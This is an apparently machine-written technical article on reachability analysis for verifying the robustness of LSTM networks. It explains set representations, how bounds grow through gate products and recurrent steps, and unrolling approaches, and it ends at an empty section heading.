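# Reachability analysis of LSTM networks: computing sets that contain every possible output

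## Input sets, reachable sets and the LSTM cell

Reachability analysis of a neural network computes a set that contains every output the network can give when its input ranges over a chosen set. It can support a proof because it covers all of these inputs together, even when there are infinitely many, whereas a test run covers only one. Computing the output set exactly takes more effort, while enclosing it in a simpler set loses precision. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) states that exact methods work only for small networks and that larger ones call for the simpler enclosing set.

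Researchers developed most reachability methods for feedforward networks, in which data pass once through a fixed stack of layers. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997.

Proofs about networks concern rather modest properties because more ambitious ones are hard to state mathematically. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), illustrates this with an animal classifier. Defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Robustness, the requirement that a small change to a picture should not change its label, is easy to state, and most of the work on LSTMs tries to prove it.

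### Where LSTMs are in use

Control engineers use LSTMs to predict how a machine or a plant will respond. In model predictive control, the controller makes such a prediction at every step and uses it to choose its next action. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* that, because an LSTM has memory, a short burst of faulty input can leave a wrong value in its state, and its predictions may then stay wrong after the input has recovered. They look for mathematical guarantees because measures of average accuracy do not capture this hazard.

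LSTMs are also used in small battery-powered sensors. Tena, Garnica and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplier-less Neural Network Inference for Low-Power Embedded LSTMs*, designed a circuit that runs LSTMs on wearable devices with 25% less energy than their baseline hardware. They list heartbeat classification and blood glucose prediction in type 1 diabetes among the medical uses of LSTMs. However, when Tan and McBeth (2026) compared LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler recurrent design) and Transformers on glucose data in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, the Transformers predicted best. *Rethinking Temporal Models for TinyML* (2026) reports that one-dimensional convolutional networks matched or beat LSTMs in accuracy on five sensor datasets while using fewer resources. An engineer starting a new design might well choose another architecture, so guarantees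 are needed mainly for LSTMs that are already in a product or that a designer prefers for other reasons.

LSTMs are still used in speech recognition as components of larger systems. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) calls the recurrent neural network transducer a dominant architecture for production systems that transcribe speech as it arrives. Its predictor, which reads the labels already emitted, is commonly an LSTM, according to *Exploring Cross-Utterance Speech Contexts for Conformer-Transducer Speech Recognition Systems* (2025). Noise in the audio reaches this LSTM only through those labels. Published proofs about speech concern a simpler arrangement, in which an LSTM reads features of the audio itself and assigns a whole utterance to a class. In the standard illustration, from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* by Ryou, Chen and colleagues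 (2020), a recogniser is given a recording of the word "stop", and the proof must show that slight noise cannot change the answer to "go".

### The question and its three answers

An input sequence x₁, …, x_T could represent a spoken word as T short frames of audio, each a vector of numbers. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to each number, so the input at step t can lie anywhere in a box Xₜ that extends ε to either side of xₜ in every coordinate. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) represent an attack on a recurrent network as a sequence of such input sets, X₁, …, X_T, instead of a sequence of points. For speech, Ryou and colleagues express ε in decibels, as the loudness of the disturbance relative to the signal.

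The reachability question must also specify an initial state, because the first step of a recurrent network has no previous state to use. Users normally set it to zero, so all the uncertainty comes from the input boxes.

Finally, verification needs a property of the output to check. In a classifier, a final layer turns the network's last state into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. If k is the correct class, robustness means that the difference sₖ − sⱼ is positive for every other class j and for every sequence an attacker could pick from the boxes. With ten classes, a verifier has nine such differences to check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states the requirement as a search for an input in the box whose output falls in the region where the decision is wrong. The property holds exactly when no such input exists.

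The reachable set R is the set of all values the network can produce from the given inputs. The property is true exactly when R does not overlap the region of wrong decisions. Since R is usually too complicated to compute, a verifier uses an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains R and may contain other points. If this larger set does not overlap the wrong region, neither does R, and the property is proved. If there is an overlap, the verifier can't tell whether the property is true, because the overlap may consist entirely of points the network can never produce.

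A verifier can therefore return one of three answers. It can report that the property is proved, or it can give a counterexample, which is an input from the box for which the network violates the property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", either because it ran out of time or because its over-approximation was too loose and its search found no counterexample.

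A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it always reaches a true or false verdict, given enough time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on the field's annual competition, the developers of the tool PyRAT state that it is sound, because its output bounds always enclose the true outputs, and that it is complete for networks built from ReLU units (explained below). An LSTM cell has no ReLU units, so the completeness claim does not cover LSTMs.

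A verification tool can easily lose soundness by relying on samples. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, samples the input box, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. That range lies inside the true one, so the search could have missed a violation, and SobolBox's developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound. The competition's scoring rules penalize wrong answers heavily. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

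A proof of robustness covers one input sequence and the sequences near it. To evaluate a whole network, researchers attempt the proof on a collection of inputs and report the certified share, the percentage for which the method completes a proof. If a verifier succeeds on 20 of 25 sequences, the certified share is 80%. The other five may be vulnerable, or the method may have been too weak to prove them safe, so a low share can be due to either the network or the verifier.

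### How a set passes through a ReLU network

A layer of a feedforward network applies an affine map to its input, multiplying it by a matrix of weights and adding a vector, and then applies an activation function to each number in the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

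The affine map is easy to handle because it turns a flat-sided shape into another flat-sided shape, which a suitable representation can record exactly. The ReLU is also easy when its input z has the same sign throughout the set. The output is then z if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. The ReLU is difficult only when z can be positive at some points in the set and negative at others.

A network with two inputs and two neurons can show this. The original input is (0.5, 0.3) and ε = 0.2, so x₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.5]. The correct class has score y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the only other class has score y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the original input, y₂ = 0.8 and y₁ = 0.2. The task is to prove that d = y₂ − y₁ is positive throughout the box.

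The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, so it is always positive and y₂ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The input to neuron y₁, z = x₁ − x₂, lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so its sign is uncertain, and a verifier has two ways to proceed.

The analysis can split the set in two. Where z ≥ 0, the neuron passes its input through, and d = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Where z < 0, the neuron outputs 0, and d = x₁ + x₂, which is more than 0.6 on that part of the box. Both cases are exact, so the smallest possible value of d is 0.2 and the property holds. However, each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give a worst case of 2ᴺ sets for a network of N neurons in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, but note that the actual number is usually much smaller.

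The alternative is to keep a single set and enclose the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, three inequalities describe the triangle:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, the upper edge is y ≤ 0.75z + 0.15. The enclosure is exact at both ends and loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle admits anything up to 0.15. To bound d from below, the verifier puts in the largest value that the triangle allows for y₁:

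d ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15

The right-hand side has its minimum over the box at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.10. This is half the true minimum of 0.20, but it is positive, so the proof is complete.

The same method fails at the slightly larger radius ε = 0.25. There z ranges over [−0.3, 0.7], the upper edge becomes y ≤ 0.7z + 0.21, and the lower bound on d drops to −0.05. Splitting confirms that the true minimum is still 0.10, so the property is true, but the triangle cannot prove it and the verifier returns "unknown" without splitting. The bound of −0.05 comes from a point where the inputs are (0.25, 0.05) and y₁ is 0.35, although the network's actual value of y₁ for those inputs is 0.2. At ε = 0.4 the property is false, because the box contains the input (0.5, −0.1), for which the correct class scores 0.4 and the other scores 0.6.

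The trade-off between the two treatments shows in their running times on real networks. Tran and Manzanas Lopez's group tested both on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their exact method, running on several processor cores, was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact solver based on logical constraints. Their triangle method was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex.

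### Ways of representing a set

The kind of set a verifier passes from layer to layer largely determines what it can prove. The simplest shapes need little computation but include the most points outside the true set. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) both use a standard small example in which the same set of points in the plane is enclosed by a box of area 4, a zonotope of area 3 and a general polyhedron of area 2.

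**Intervals.** An interval records only the smallest and largest value of each quantity, so it loses every relation between quantities. In the two-neuron example, intervals give y₂ in [0.4, 1.2] and y₁ in [0, 0.6], and subtracting them gives a lower bound of −0.2 for d. That bound combines the smallest y₂, which occurs at x₁ = 0.3, with the largest y₁, which occurs at x₁ = 0.7. Intervals are very fast to compute, and verifiers that use better sets still rely on them to find neurons whose sign is uncertain.

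A **zonotope** represents each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared coefficients, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.2e₁ and x₂ = 0.3 + 0.2e₂, so z = 0.2 + 0.2e₁ − 0.2e₂. Linear relations are preserved because e₁ and e₂ appear in every expression that depends on the inputs, and affine maps are exact. However, the coefficients vary independently, so the shape must be symmetric about its centre. A triangle is not symmetric, so a zonotope has to enclose the ReLU in a parallelogram, and each uncertain neuron adds a new coefficient to cover the gap. The competition tools CORA and PyRAT build on zonotopes.

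**Star sets.** Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and a weighted sum of basis vectors, but it adds linear constraints on the weights. It contains all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ for which Cα ≤ d, where C is a matrix and d a vector of limits. Any bounded convex shape with flat sides can be described exactly this way. Affine maps change only the centre and the basis vectors, and cutting the set along a plane only adds a constraint, so splitting at a ReLU is also exact. When the verifier encloses instead of splitting, it keeps all three sides of the triangle, which adds one weight and three constraints for each uncertain neuron. Finding the range of a single quantity requires linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The tools NNV and nnenum use star sets.

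**Linear bounds with back-substitution.** Another family of methods stores bounds for each neuron instead of a shape. DeepPoly, a widely used example, gives each neuron a smallest and a largest value, plus a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of earlier neurons. To bound a quantity at the output, the verifier starts with a linear expression for it and replaces each neuron in the expression with one of that neuron's linear bounds. For a lower bound, the verifier uses the neuron's lower bound if its coefficient is positive and its upper bound if the coefficient is negative (*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, 2025). In the formula of *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), each term cᵢnᵢ becomes cᵢLᵢ if cᵢ ≥ 0 and cᵢUᵢ otherwise, where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds of the neuron nᵢ. The verifier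 repeats this layer by layer until only inputs remain, then inserts the worst-case input values. The calculation of 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15 above was a back-substitution through one layer.

This method keeps the dependence on the inputs all the way to the output, and it runs well on graphics processors. It keeps only one lower bound per neuron, either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, so it discards one side of the triangle. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds of this kind with splitting.

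The table compares the enclosures on the two-neuron example with ε = 0.2. Area refers to the region enclosed around the graph of the uncertain ReLU.

| Method | Area around the ReLU | Range found for d |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting (exact) | 0 | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| Star set with triangle | 0.06 | 0.10 to 1.00 |
| Linear bounds, using y ≥ z | 0.08 | 0.10 to 1.00 |
| Zonotope | 0.12 | 0.10 to 1.05 |
| Intervals | 0.48 | −0.20 to 1.20 |

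Every method except intervals proves the property. Of these, the methods that avoid splitting all give the same lower bound, because they share the upper edge of the triangle. The methods differ more as networks get deeper. On the ACAS Xu networks, the star-set method proved many properties that a zonotope method and DeepPoly failed to prove.

**Hybrid zonotopes** are a later addition. *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (Glunt, Siefert and colleagues, 2025) describes a set using two kinds of coefficients, all subject to linear equations. Some vary continuously between −1 and 1, and the others can only be −1 or 1. Each combination of the two-valued coefficients selects one flat-sided piece, so n of them can compactly describe a union of up to 2ⁿ pieces. A ReLU graph consists of two straight segments, so it needs only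 one two-valued coefficient to be exact. The number of cases is still exponential, but the verifier can postpone enumerating them until it has a question to answer.

### The LSTM cell

An LSTM passes two vectors from one time step to the next: the cell state c, which serves as its longer-term memory, and the hidden state h, which the rest of the network sees. At step t the cell combines the previous hidden state with the new input xₜ, written [hₜ₋₁, xₜ], and computes:

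```
(1)  fₜ = σ(W_f [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)        forget gate
(2)  iₜ = σ(W_i [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)        input gate
(3)  gₜ = tanh(W_g [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_g)     candidate
(4)  oₜ = σ(W_o [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)        output gate
(5)  cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ            new cell state
(6)  hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)                  new hidden state
```

The matrices W and vectors b are fixed after training. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) takes values between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent tanh between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors.

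A gate has one value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state, and this value sets how much passes through. The forget gate sets what fraction of the old cell state remains. The candidate holds new content, and the input gate sets how much of it to add. The output gate sets how much of the new cell state, after tanh is applied, appears in the hidden state. Suppose one entry of the cell state is 2.0, the forget gate is at 0.9, the candidate is −0.4 and the input gate is at 0.5. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6. With the output gate at 0.7, the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.65.

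The expressions inside the brackets of equations (1) to (4) are affine maps of the previous hidden state and the input, which zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds all handle exactly. The sigmoid and tanh are functions of one variable, so a verifier can enclose each between two straight lines, much as it encloses a ReLU in a triangle. Splitting the input range of these functions helps less than it does for a ReLU. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, point out that a ReLU becomes exact on each branch after a split, whereas tanh and sigmoid remain curved and only get tighter linear bounds. The argument that makes a ReLU verifier complete therefore does not carry over to an LSTM.

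The multiplications in equations (5) and (6) have no counterpart in an ordinary feedforward network. Each cell contains three gate products:

| Gate product | Form | Role |
|---|---|---|
| fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ | σ(x)·y | carries the old memory forward |
| iₜ ⊙ gₜ | σ(x)·tanh(y) | adds new content |
| oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | σ(x)·tanh(y) | exposes the memory as the hidden state |

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, identify these products as the central challenge in verifying an LSTM. When the input is a set, both factors vary, and the graph of the product is a curved surface over a rectangle instead of a curve over an interval. None of the representations above can express such a product exactly, so the verifier has to enclose it, which loses some precision.

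The products also differ in how far their values can range. The two of the form σ(x)·tanh(y) always lie between −1 and 1, so every entry of the hidden state does too. The cell state has no such fixed limit. Each step can add almost 1 to an entry's magnitude, so after T steps from a zero start, equation (5) guarantees only that each entry lies between −T and T. With a zero start, f₁ ⊙ c₀ is zero and needs no enclosure, but from the second step on, all three products need one for every entry of the state. An LSTM with 32 state entries that reads ten inputs has close to a thousand products to enclose, and the enclosures from one step become part of the input to the next.

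## Why the computed sets grow too large inside an LSTM

A verifier can enclose every gate and every product of an LSTM fairly tightly and still compute a set many times larger than the reachable set. The excess has several sources, which call for different remedies. Calculations with one or two numbers can show how much each one can enlarge the set.

### Curved activation functions

Splitting the input interval can make the enclosure of a ReLU exact, but for tanh it only shrinks the error. Over the interval [0, 1], tanh rises from 0 to 0.762 and curves downwards. A verifier can enclose it between the straight line through its end points and a parallel line that touches the curve from above, which leaves a vertical gap of 0.082. Splitting the interval at 0.5 and enclosing each half separately reduces the gap to 0.014 on the left and 0.023 on the right. Each further halving divides the gap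 by about four. Ten pieces of equal width bring it below 0.001, and about 310 bring it below 0.000001. The sigmoid behaves in the same way.

Those counts are for a single function. An LSTM with 32 state entries evaluates 160 sigmoids and tanhs at every step, or 1,600 over ten steps, and splitting each of them once would give 2¹⁶⁰⁰ cases. A ReLU network usually needs fewer splits than its worst case because the inputs to many of its neurons keep the same sign, but a sigmoid or tanh adds some error whenever its input varies at all.

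Zero is the only sensible place to split a ReLU, but the best place to split an LSTM's nonlinearities is not obvious. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) choose the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the split. In their illustration of an LSTM, that point is 0.86.

Recurrence alone does not rule out exact analysis. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute exact reachable sets for recurrent networks whose activation functions are all ReLUs. For other activation functions, they suggest using an approximate set instead.

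No one knows whether an algorithm could always settle a verification question about a network with smooth activation functions. The answer depends on a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which asks whether some procedure can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Such a procedure exists for statements without the exponential, and none can exist if the statements may also contain the sine function. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that verifying feedforward networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to Tarski's problem, by translating each problem into the other. For networks with only piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, verification is NP-complete, which means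 that it can take very long but always ends.

An LSTM that runs for a fixed number of steps uses only arithmetic and exponentials, so a procedure for Tarski's problem would answer questions about it too. This includes the gate products, since Tarski's statements already allow multiplication. In September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still listed the existence of such a procedure as a conjecture. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that it would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) found a new route to this implication in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. *Verisig* (2018), a work on control systems that contain neural networks, had already concluded that reachability for sigmoid networks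 is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

This open problem matters less to an engineer than it might seem, because splitting the input box might go on forever only when the smallest difference between the correct score and a rival score is exactly zero. If the smallest difference is 0.05, a verifier that splits the box finely enough will eventually prove that the difference is positive, and if it is −0.05, a fine enough search will find a counterexample. *Verisig* notes that the problem becomes decidable if every constraint may be relaxed by a small fixed amount. Isac and colleagues note that the reachability problem with a tolerance is NP-complete, for smooth activation functions as well as for ReLU. The practical obstacle is therefore the number of pieces into which the box must be split for a proof.

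### Factors that share an input

Multiplication loses precision in a different way. Suppose a gate equals σ(−2x) and the candidate equals tanh(2x), where x ranges over [0, 1]. As x increases, the gate falls from 0.5 to 0.119 while the candidate rises from 0 to 0.964. Interval arithmetic multiplies the extremes and bounds the product by [0, 0.482]. The upper limit combines a gate value that occurs only at x = 0 with a candidate value that occurs only at x = 1.

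The true maximum follows from the substitution t = e²ˣ, which gives

```
σ(−2x) = 1/(1 + t)
tanh(2x) = (t² − 1)/(t² + 1)

σ(−2x)·tanh(2x) = (t − 1)/(t² + 1)
```

The derivative of the last expression is zero when t² − 2t − 1 = 0. The only positive solution is t = 1 + √2, which corresponds to x ≈ 0.441 and is within the allowed range. The product there is (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207. The product is 0 at x = 0 and about 0.115 at x = 1, so its true range is about [0, 0.207]. Interval arithmetic gives a range 2.3 times as wide, even though it computes the range of each factor exactly.

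The amount of precision lost depends on the signs of the weights. If the gate were σ(2x), the gate and the candidate would rise together and both reach their maximum at x = 1, so interval arithmetic would find the exact range, [0, 0.849]. Trained networks contain some gates and candidates that rise together and others that move in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell from the architecture alone how much precision a given LSTM will lose.

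Splitting the input range reduces the error slowly. With two equal pieces, the upper limit of the original product falls from 0.482 to 0.381, and with four it falls to 0.288. Splitting is practical for one input, but a sequence of ten frames with ten numbers each has a hundred inputs, and halving every range would produce 2¹⁰⁰ boxes.

Linear bounds recover part of the lost precision because they keep the dependence on x. A verifier that uses them bounds σ(u)·tanh(v) from above with a plane, then substitutes u = −2x and v = 2x. However, it usually constructs the plane over the whole rectangle of values that u and v can take separately. In the example, this rectangle includes the corner u = 0, v = 2, which the network can never reach. The product is 0.482 at that corner and 0 at the opposite one, so any plane above the surface must have a height of at least 0.241 halfway between them. That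 midpoint corresponds to x = 0.5, a possible input, so no single plane over this rectangle can give an upper limit below 0.241, although the true maximum is 0.207.

In each of the three gate products in an LSTM cell, the factors share inputs. The gates and the candidate at step t all depend on the same hidden state hₜ₋₁ and input xₜ. The old cell state cₜ₋₁ was computed from earlier inputs that also shaped hₜ₋₁, on which the forget gate depends. The new cell state cₜ enters both the tanh used in computing the hidden state and the next step's product with the forget gate. Shi and colleagues point out that splitting the range of cₜ therefore affects two nonlinear operations at once.

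If a verifier treats two uses of a quantity as separate quantities, it allows them to take different values at the same time. Glunt and colleagues give the example of sin(x) + sin²(x). When their software approximated sin(x) twice, the two copies could take different values for the same x. Sharing one copy made the set tighter and avoided eight piecewise approximations. In interval arithmetic, if s lies in [−1, 1], then s² lies in [0, 1] and the sum of these intervals is [−1, 2], although s + s² is never below −0.25.

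### Errors that return through the state

In a feedforward network, an enclosure error passes through the remaining layers and then leaves. In an LSTM it enters the state, and the next step takes the enlarged state as its input. A simple model of this uses the width w(t), the distance between the largest and smallest values that the verifier allows for a state entry after step t:

```
w(t) = g·w(t−1) + e,    w(0) = 0
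```

The growth factor g is the proportion of the old width that survives one step (it is unrelated to the candidate gₜ in the cell equations). The term e is the new width that each step adds, partly from the perturbed input and partly from the enclosures. When g differs from 1, the width after T steps is e(1 − gᵀ)/(1 − g). With e = 0.01 the model gives:

| Steps | g = 0.9 | g = 1.0 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
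| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 0.099 | 0.40 | 73.4 |

At g = 0.9, the width approaches 0.1 as the sequence gets longer, but at g = 1.2 it grows exponentially, so errors made early in the sequence matter most. After 20 steps, the 0.01 added at the first step has grown to 0.32, while the 0.01 added at the last step has not grown. Lin and Hong tighten bounds at early steps before later ones for the same reason.

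Their results on small LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits are consistent with this. They tested 50 images at increasing perturbation radii up to 0.1. With 32 state entries, the bounds without splitting failed at some radius for 16 images when the network read each image in one step, 34 when it used two steps, and all 50 when it used four. They attribute the difficulty of longer sequences to the gate enclosures that every step adds. Part of the increase may be real vulnerability, though, because the attacker in these tests can disturb every step and so has more chances to change the output in a longer sequence.

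The forget gate contributes most directly to g. If its value f and the old cell state c are both positive and each lies in a known interval, the width of their product is

```
f_max·c_max − f_min·c_min = f_max·(c_max − c_min) + c_min·(f_max − f_min)
```

The first term on the right is the old width multiplied by the forget gate. Because the gate is always below 1, this term alone would make the width shrink. But it may shrink very slowly, because an LSTM retains information over many steps by keeping its forget gate close to 1. With the gate at 0.98, an error in the cell state takes about 34 steps to halve.

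The second term is the uncertainty of the forget gate multiplied by the size of the cell state. Suppose the input to the forget gate's sigmoid lies between 2.0 and 2.4, so the gate lies between 0.881 and 0.917. If the old cell state lies in [3.9, 4.1], the product has a width of 0.32, about 60% more than the cell state's original width of 0.20, even though the gate is below 1. If the old cell state lies in the equally wide interval [0.4, 0.6], the product has a width of only 0.198. A verifier can therefore stay precise while an LSTM's cell state is small, then lose precision rapidly as the cell state grows.

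The recurrent weights determine how uncertain the forget gate becomes. The gate's input is a weighted sum of the hidden state and the new input, and in interval arithmetic the widths of the terms add up regardless of the signs of the weights. With 32 recurrent weights of size 0.25 and an interval of width 0.05 for each entry of the hidden state, the sum has a width of 32 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.4, as assumed in the example. The sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so it reduces this width to at most a quarter, and the cell state then multiplies the remaining width. The recurrent weights of the other gates and of the candidate add uncertainty in the same way.

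The value of g also depends on how the verifier represents sets. Consider a linear update that replaces two state entries, a and b, by 0.7(a + b) and 0.7(a − b). Applying it twice multiplies both entries by 0.98, so after 20 steps the true set is 18% narrower in each direction. Interval arithmetic does not track that the two new entries depend on the same a and b, so each step multiplies both widths by 1.4. After 20 steps its intervals are 837 times as wide as at the start. Zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds with back-substitution all handle this update exactly.

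These representations still lose precision at the nonlinear operations. The input determines the error between a gate's true value and the line that bounds it, but the verifier lets that error take any value within its bounds. Later steps then combine these errors in ways that no real input could produce. A better representation can therefore bring the computed g closer to the network's own growth factor, but usually cannot match it. If the network amplifies small differences between states, the reachable set itself grows, and no verifier can make it smaller. For some LSTMs, conditions on the weights guarantee that these differences shrink toward zero.

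The model underestimates the width because it treats e as a constant. In the tanh example, halving an interval divided the gap by about four, so the gap grows roughly with the square of the width. Adding a term 0.2·w(t−1)² to the model with g = 0.9 and e = 0.01 raises the final width from 0.10 to 0.138. With that term included, increasing e to 0.015 makes the width keep growing instead of settling. A slightly larger perturbation radius can therefore make a useful bound useless.

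### Limits on the state

Each entry of the hidden state h stays between −1 and 1, so its width can never exceed 2. With g = 1.2 and e = 0.01, the width predicted by the model passes this limit at step 21. From then on, the analysis gives no tighter bounds on the entry than −1 and 1, which were known before it began.

Unlike the hidden state h, the cell state c can keep growing. If the inputs to the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate are all held at 5, the two gates are at 0.993 and the candidate is at 0.9999. Starting from zero, c reaches about 18.7 after 20 steps, while h remains below 1. The update equation guarantees the range [−1, 1] only for h, although Glunt and colleagues state it for both vectors. A verifier that relied on this range for c could exclude values that the network produces, which would make it unsound.

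A verifier can bound the cell state c if it shows that the forget gate stays below some value F < 1. Each step then multiplies the magnitude of an entry by at most F and adds less than 1, so if the entry starts at zero, its magnitude stays below 1/(1 − F). This bound is 10 for F = 0.9 and 100 for F = 0.99. Such bounds are sound but often too loose to help, especially because a large cell state multiplies the uncertainty of the forget gate.

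Sigmoid and tanh flatten out for inputs far from zero. This saturation can help the verifier, but it can also hide the verifier's failure. If c lies in [3, 8], then tanh(c) lies between 0.995 and 1, so an uncertainty of 5 shrinks to 0.005. Similarly, a gate's output varies by only 0.016 when its input lies in [4, 6], compared with 0.46 when its input lies in [−1, 1]. An LSTM is therefore easier to analyse when its gates are almost fully open or closed than when they are about half open.

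Saturation does not help in this way when the interval is wide and contains zero. If c lies in [−3, 3], then tanh(c) can be anywhere between −0.995 and 0.995, which is almost the full range of tanh. The recurrent weights then carry this uncertainty into the gates at the next step. If all 32 entries of the hidden state range over [−1, 1] and the recurrent weights have size 0.3, the input to a gate can vary by 9.6 in either direction, and the gate can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. When every gate can vary this much, the computed range of each cell-state entry grows by nearly 1 in both directions at each further step.

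A finite output set therefore does not show that the analysis has succeeded. Suppose a classifier's final layer computes the difference between two scores by giving each of the 32 hidden entries a weight of 0.2 or −0.2. Each entry lies between −1 and 1, so the difference always lies between −6.4 and 6.4, whatever the input sequence or perturbation radius. If a verifier computes the range [−6.3, 6.3], the result is sound and bounded but does not determine which class scores higher. A user can detect this problem by computing the range from −1 ≤ h ≤ 1 alone and comparing it with the verifier's range. If the two are nearly the same, the analysis has used almost no information from the input set.

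## Following the state over a fixed number of steps

An analyst who knows the length T of the input sequence has two ways to deal with recurrence. One is to rewrite the whole run as a single feedforward network and give it to an existing verifier. The other is to compute the set of possible states after the first step, use it to compute the set after the second step, and continue to the end. Researchers worked out both approaches on recurrent networks with ReLU activations, which have a single state vector and no gate products:

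```
hₜ = ReLU(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b)
```

A ReLU network of this kind shows what recurrence alone costs, before the curved functions and multiplications of an LSTM add their own errors.

### Unrolling

Unrolling turns a recurrent network run for T steps into a feedforward network with T copies of the cell, all with the same weights. Copy t takes the input xₜ and the state from copy t − 1. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two networks give the same output for every input sequence of length T, so anything proved about the unrolled network's outputs also holds for the original over those T steps.

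A feedforward network receives its whole input at the first layer, but copy t of the cell uses xₜ only at layer t, so the layers before it have to pass xₜ along. Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. "Input on Start" multiplies every input by W_x in the first layer and passes on the products, each of which has as many numbers as the hidden state. "Input on Demand" passes on the raw inputs and multiplies each one by W_x at the layer where it is used, which takes less space if an input has fewer numbers than the hidden state.

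The tool RNSVerify translates the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, a binary variable selects which of its two branches is active. The translation is exact, so RNSVerify is sound and complete for a fixed number of steps.

They tested it on a recurrent network with 16 hidden units, trained to balance a pendulum by pushing it left or right. The pendulum started upright or leaning slightly to the right, and they checked whether it could be more than a given angle to the left of vertical after n steps. For three steps and a limit of π/70, or 0.045 radians, the tool found that it could. In its counterexample, the pendulum started upright and at rest, the network pushed left at every step, and the pendulum ended 0.046 radians to the left.

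| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

Going from four steps to eight multiplies the number of variables by 4.5 or 3.1, rather than by 2, because the pendulum responds to every push. The program therefore needs a separate unrolling for each step up to n, and each unrolling also includes the inputs it has not yet used. Checking only the final output of a recurrent network takes one unrolling, in which the number of state ReLUs is proportional to T. A 16-unit network still has 128 of them after eight steps.

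The two versions compute the same function and took about equally long to solve at two steps. At eight steps, the solver needed between 240 and 693 seconds with Input on Start but about 0.7 seconds with Input on Demand. Solving time did not rise steadily with the number of steps. With a limit of π/10, Input on Demand took 32 seconds for seven steps and 0.7 seconds for eight, possibly because a solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

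### Passing star sets from step to step

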